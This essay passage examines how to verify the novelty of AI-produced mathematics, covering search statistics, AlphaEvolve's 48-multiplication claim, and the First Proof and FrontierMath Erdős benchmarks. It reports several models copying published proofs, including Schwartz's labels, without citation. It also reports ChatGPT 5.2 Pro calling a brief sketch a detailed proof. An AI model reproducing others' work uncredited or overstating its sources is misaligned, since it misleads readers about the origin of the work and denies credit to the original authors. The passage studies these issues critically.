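If the search finds a related paper, someone has to compare the proofs as well as the statements. A new theorem can have a proof translated from a published one, and a known theorem can have a new proof, as with problem 281. The comparison should also include arguments posted in discussion threads. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn had already posted on the problem's page. Unusual notation or labels shared by both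 proofs are a particularly strong sign of borrowing.

Specialists should see the result before any announcement, ideally including the people who wrote the closest papers. They may remember a remark that no index lists, and they can tell how far the result goes beyond what the field already knows. Two mathematicians spent several days on a problem in computability theory for a test of AI systems. A referee pointed out that an expert who knew two lines of earlier work could have solved it in a few hours.

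The next step is to publish the result as provisional and wait for comments. Waiting carries the risk that somebody else will announce the same result first. Feng and colleagues finished their checks before releasing anything, and meanwhile other people solved several of the same problems. Researchers can establish a date without announcing a discovery by posting an encrypted proof and releasing the key later, as Abouzaid and colleagues did with the answers to their questions.

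Finally, the claim should go no further than the evidence.

| What people have established | What they can say |
|---|---|
| The model cited a paper that solves the problem | The model found a published solution |
| Someone had proved the theorem by another method | The model gave a new proof of a known theorem |
| Non-specialists searched and found nothing | We know of no earlier solution, and this is how we searched |
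| Specialists who had worked on the problem knew of no solution | This is the first known solution |

GPT-f was an early theorem-proving model. Its developers reported that 23 of its proofs, which were shorter than the existing ones, had been accepted into Metamath, a library of formal proofs. Jiang and colleagues call this a concrete contribution but caution against describing it as the discovery of new theorems.

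A complete claim also needs to include how people got the result. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, with blanks for the tools, the cost, the human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the work. The claim "AI solved an open problem" omits nearly all of these details.

### How much a failed search tells us

In mathematics, a certificate is evidence that lets others confirm an answer. For example, the equation 91 = 7 × 13 is a certificate that 91 isn't prime. Bubeck and colleagues call a literature search that finds no earlier solution a "soft certificate" because it makes an earlier solution less likely but can't rule one out. The value of such a search depends on how likely an earlier solution was to begin with and how good the search was.

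Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a solution is already in print, close to the share of AI solutions in Tao's register for which someone later found a precedent. Suppose also that a search finds an existing solution 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 such problems, 30 have a published solution, and the search finds 24 of them and misses 6. It also finds nothing for the other 70, so it fails for 76 problems in total. Since 6 of those 76 have a published solution, the chance that one exists after a failed search is about 8 percent.

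If p is the initial chance that a solution has already been published, and s is the share of such solutions that the search finds, the chance that a published solution exists after a failed search is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

| Initial chance of a published solution | Share the search finds | Chance after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 80% | 23% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% |

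The last row could describe a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades, and the third row could describe an obscure question with an easy answer. The same search is therefore much more convincing for the famous problem. The 80 percent is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how often mathematicians find an earlier solution when one exists. In Gupta and Pruthi's test on disguised papers in another field, GPT-4o's searches found the source about 77 percent of the time.

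A second search helps less than it would if the first had missed its six solutions at random. Those six probably have unhelpful titles, unfamiliar vocabulary or an answer in a side remark, which would make them hard for the second search to find too. If it finds only one in five of them, 4.8 remain, and the chance is still 6.4 percent. If the second search also found 80 percent of existing solutions, independently of the first, only 1.2 of the six would remain, and the chance would fall to 1.2/71.2, or 1.7 percent.

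Alexeev and Mixon missed Marshall Hall's counterexample to problem 707, and so did the language models. Asking ten more models might have added very little. A different kind of search, such as asking a specialist, is more useful. If the specialist would recognise half of the six missed solutions, asking them lowers the chance of a missed solution to about 4 percent.

Anyone who publishes a search that found no earlier result should list the databases, search terms, languages and models they used, the date, and their own field, so that the next person can look somewhere else.

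### AlphaEvolve and the condition that entries commute

The exact conditions of a result can determine whether it is new. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The company presented this as the first improvement in 56 years on Volker Strassen's method, which needs 49. But methods that use 46 multiplications had been in print since 1970.

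A 4 × 4 matrix is a table of numbers with four rows and four columns. Each entry in the product of two such matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. This normally takes four multiplications per entry, or 64 for all 16 entries. Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices.

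Shmuel Winograd had found a different saving in 1968. For numbers,

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so we can calculate each of these products once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes two multiplications for each of the 16 entries, two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, or 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 in total. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970 with a variant that divides by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later reached 46 without the division.

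These methods work only if the entries commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. Expanding (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) gives the term y₂x₂, while the formula needs x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices.

This matters because people apply such methods to large matrices by dividing the matrices into blocks. A 16 × 16 matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 table whose entries are 4 × 4 matrices. Those entries don't commute, so the methods with 46 multiplications fail at this level. Strassen's method works and takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 multiplications, while AlphaEvolve's takes 48 × 48 = 2,304.

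| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | Entries need not commute |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Entries must commute |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Entries must commute and allow division by 2 |
| DeepMind's AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex arithmetic, entries need not commute |

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices that uses 48 multiplications and also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. It is not the fastest known method for complex numbers alone, because they commute and 46 multiplications are enough. A search for "4 × 4 matrix multiplication" would turn up Waksman's paper, which gives a 46-multiplication method, and might lead a hasty reader to dismiss the result. Someone who searched only for improvements on Strassen would not notice that AlphaEvolve's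 method is the fastest known only among methods that also work on blocks.

### What a formal proof leaves open

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct but not that it is new, so Jiang and colleagues treat correctness and originality as separate kinds of evidence. Other kinds include the human contribution and the record of how people obtained the result.

A program could in principle compare each new theorem with all the theorems already written in Lean, but it would miss most earlier work because, as Feng and colleagues note, only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in that form. A Lean proof can also pass the checker without citing any references, even if it follows a published argument line by line.

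Formal proofs still make the novelty check easier. They save specialists from searching for precedents for a false theorem, and the formal statement shows exactly which conditions the proof uses.

### First Proof's unpublished lemmas

One way to limit the problem in advance is to test models on questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. Abouzaid and colleagues began such a project, First Proof, in February 2026. The first ten questions came from the organisers' own research, and most were lemmas (smaller results needed for a larger proof) with proofs of no more than about five pages. The answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum. Models could search the web freely because it was not supposed to contain the answers.

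With training on their chats switched off, the organisers tried about 20 questions on commercial models and kept only those for which no model revealed an earlier answer. Even so, some of the final ten turned out to be partly public.

The first question, from Martin Hairer, was whether adding a smooth function to a certain random field from quantum physics changes it so much that one could always tell the two apart. He had earlier posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

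Tamara Kolda's question was about calculations with large tables of data that have missing entries. The model's method was faster than hers and used an idea that she had not seen but found obvious in hindsight. Knowing that models often reproduce existing solutions, she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in an older paper, which the model had not cited. A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of another, so two tables with a million entries each produce a trillion. "Matvec" means multiplying a matrix by a vector, and "subsampled" means doing so only for the entries one needs. The search worked because Kolda described the trick in the solution instead of the original question.

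Joe Kileel also judged one answer to his question essentially correct. The question was a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024, although the model's proof differed from his. So both of the answers that contributors rated correct or essentially correct in these tests were close to published work. Two answers are too few to show a pattern, but they show that an unpublished answer can still depend on published ideas.

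The organisers invited everyone to try the questions for a week, but had little control over how people obtained the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for the company to present. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that models together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself.

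*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round. Contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the provider kept no data. Two candidate problems were dropped during preliminary tests. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search found a reference from which the answer to the other quickly followed. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 specialists reviewed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade.

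Richard Schwartz contributed a problem to First Proof that was close to his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3, or about 1.73, times as long as it is wide. The new problem replaced smooth paper with surfaces made of flat triangles that can stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so the published theorem doesn't apply directly. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know the proof might work on it for years.

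Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. Several solutions borrowed phrases from his paper line by line, including the term "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The organisers write that they would have flagged the same text as plagiarism if a person had submitted it. The borrowing was easy to interpret because Schwartz had stated in writing beforehand which paper mattered and how much it would help.

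Referees commented on citations and novelty, but the organisers told them not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A solution could therefore pass without giving proper credit, so the seven solved problems are evidence about correctness. The referees' comments are better evidence of new arguments. On a problem about random heat flow, for instance, one system impressed them with an approach that differed from the human solution.

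In the third round, whose solutions came out on 14 October 2026, the best system solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Both systems could search the web. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) also used unpublished answers, for ten number theory problems that a computer can check numerically. Problems with unpublished answers are hard to collect because somebody has to solve each one and withhold the solution, and a problem can no longer be used this way once its solution is public.

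### Choosing problems that specialists have tried to solve

Adamczewski and Bloom took the opposite approach in FrontierMath Erdős, a test from September 2026 that uses problems nobody is known to have solved. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems then listed as open on his site and turned them into 68 precise conjectures. He chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. Most had received a lot of attention for decades.

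Many problems listed as open already had a complete solution in the literature, so Adamczewski and Bloom's claim that an open problem has none for a model to reproduce is too strong as a general statement. Choosing problems that specialists have tried to solve makes the claim much more plausible, because an overlooked solution is unlikely to begin with.

Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best published construction had brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction, so the answer is no. A specialist who follows the record for this problem would very likely know of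 any earlier disproof.

The models worked without internet access but had a stored collection of 476,000 mathematical papers from 2022 or earlier. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including problem 1.

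Even these results do not show how new the ideas are. For example, Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 six times, and after only a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three different arguments. The test will also become less reliable over time, because the new proofs can enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture whose solution appeared before a model's training cut-off.

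### Rules on attribution and disclosure

Tao's register comes with warnings that its classifications are provisional and that it leaves out most failed attempts. He summarized the second problem in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) makes broader recommendations. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and a working group published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It says mathematicians should disclose their use of AI in a separate section of each paper and remain solely responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the citations. Because AI tools attribute ideas poorly, authors should also actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and say in the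 paper if they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

The last recommendation suits unattributed reproduction, because an author who suspects that a model's argument came from existing work, but can't find the source, can say so. The declaration isn't binding, though, and it doesn't specify how thorough the search should be.

arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, has asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI and does not let them list an AI tool as an author. It holds authors fully responsible for a paper's contents, including any plagiarised passages or incorrect references that a tool produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, also rules out AI authors and asks authors to disclose how they used AI tools.

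These rules hold someone responsible for missing credit but don't require a documented search for earlier work. They also don't cover announcements on social media or company websites, where most of the disputed claims first appeared. The Leiden working group therefore wants mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

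### The cost of checking

One objection is that such a thorough procedure takes too much work for minor results. By OpenAI's estimate, its ten solutions of August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, while First Proof needed 30 specialists to judge solutions to ten problems. Feng and colleagues say the right expert could easily have answered any of the open questions that Aletheia solved. If so, checking whether somebody had already answered them may not be worth several experts' time.

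For a minor result, a quick search is reasonable if the claim is equally modest. "We searched for an afternoon and found no earlier solution" tells readers how limited the search was. A company that wants to announce a breakthrough needs specialists in the field to check for earlier work first.

Deciding who should pay for the check is harder. Volunteers, such as the people who comment on Bloom's site, currently do much of the work, although the companies get most of the publicity. The fairest arrangement is for whoever announces a discovery to pay, because they benefit from the claim and decide how strongly to word it. This would also discourage people from releasing many results that nobody has compared with the literature.

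A company that pays reviewers may influence them. First Proof has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives each referee modest research funding. To limit the companies' influence, it accepts only unconditional donations, bars its problem contributors from working for AI companies during the project, and publishes the referees' reports. Paying reviewers also doesn't increase the number of specialists. In some fields only a few people could recognise an old result in unfamiliar language, and checking an AI's proof takes time from their own research.

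Human mathematicians seldom document a literature search, yet their results seldom turn out to be redundant, as Feng and colleagues note. A specialist who has worked on a problem for a year has usually read the nearby papers, and so has done much of the search before finding a proof. An amateur who gets a proof from a chatbot in an hour hasn't done that reading, and neither has a company that runs a model on hundreds of problems at once. This difference is a reason to ask for a documented search when AI produces the result, though some people may object that doing so holds AI to a higher standard than human mathematicians.
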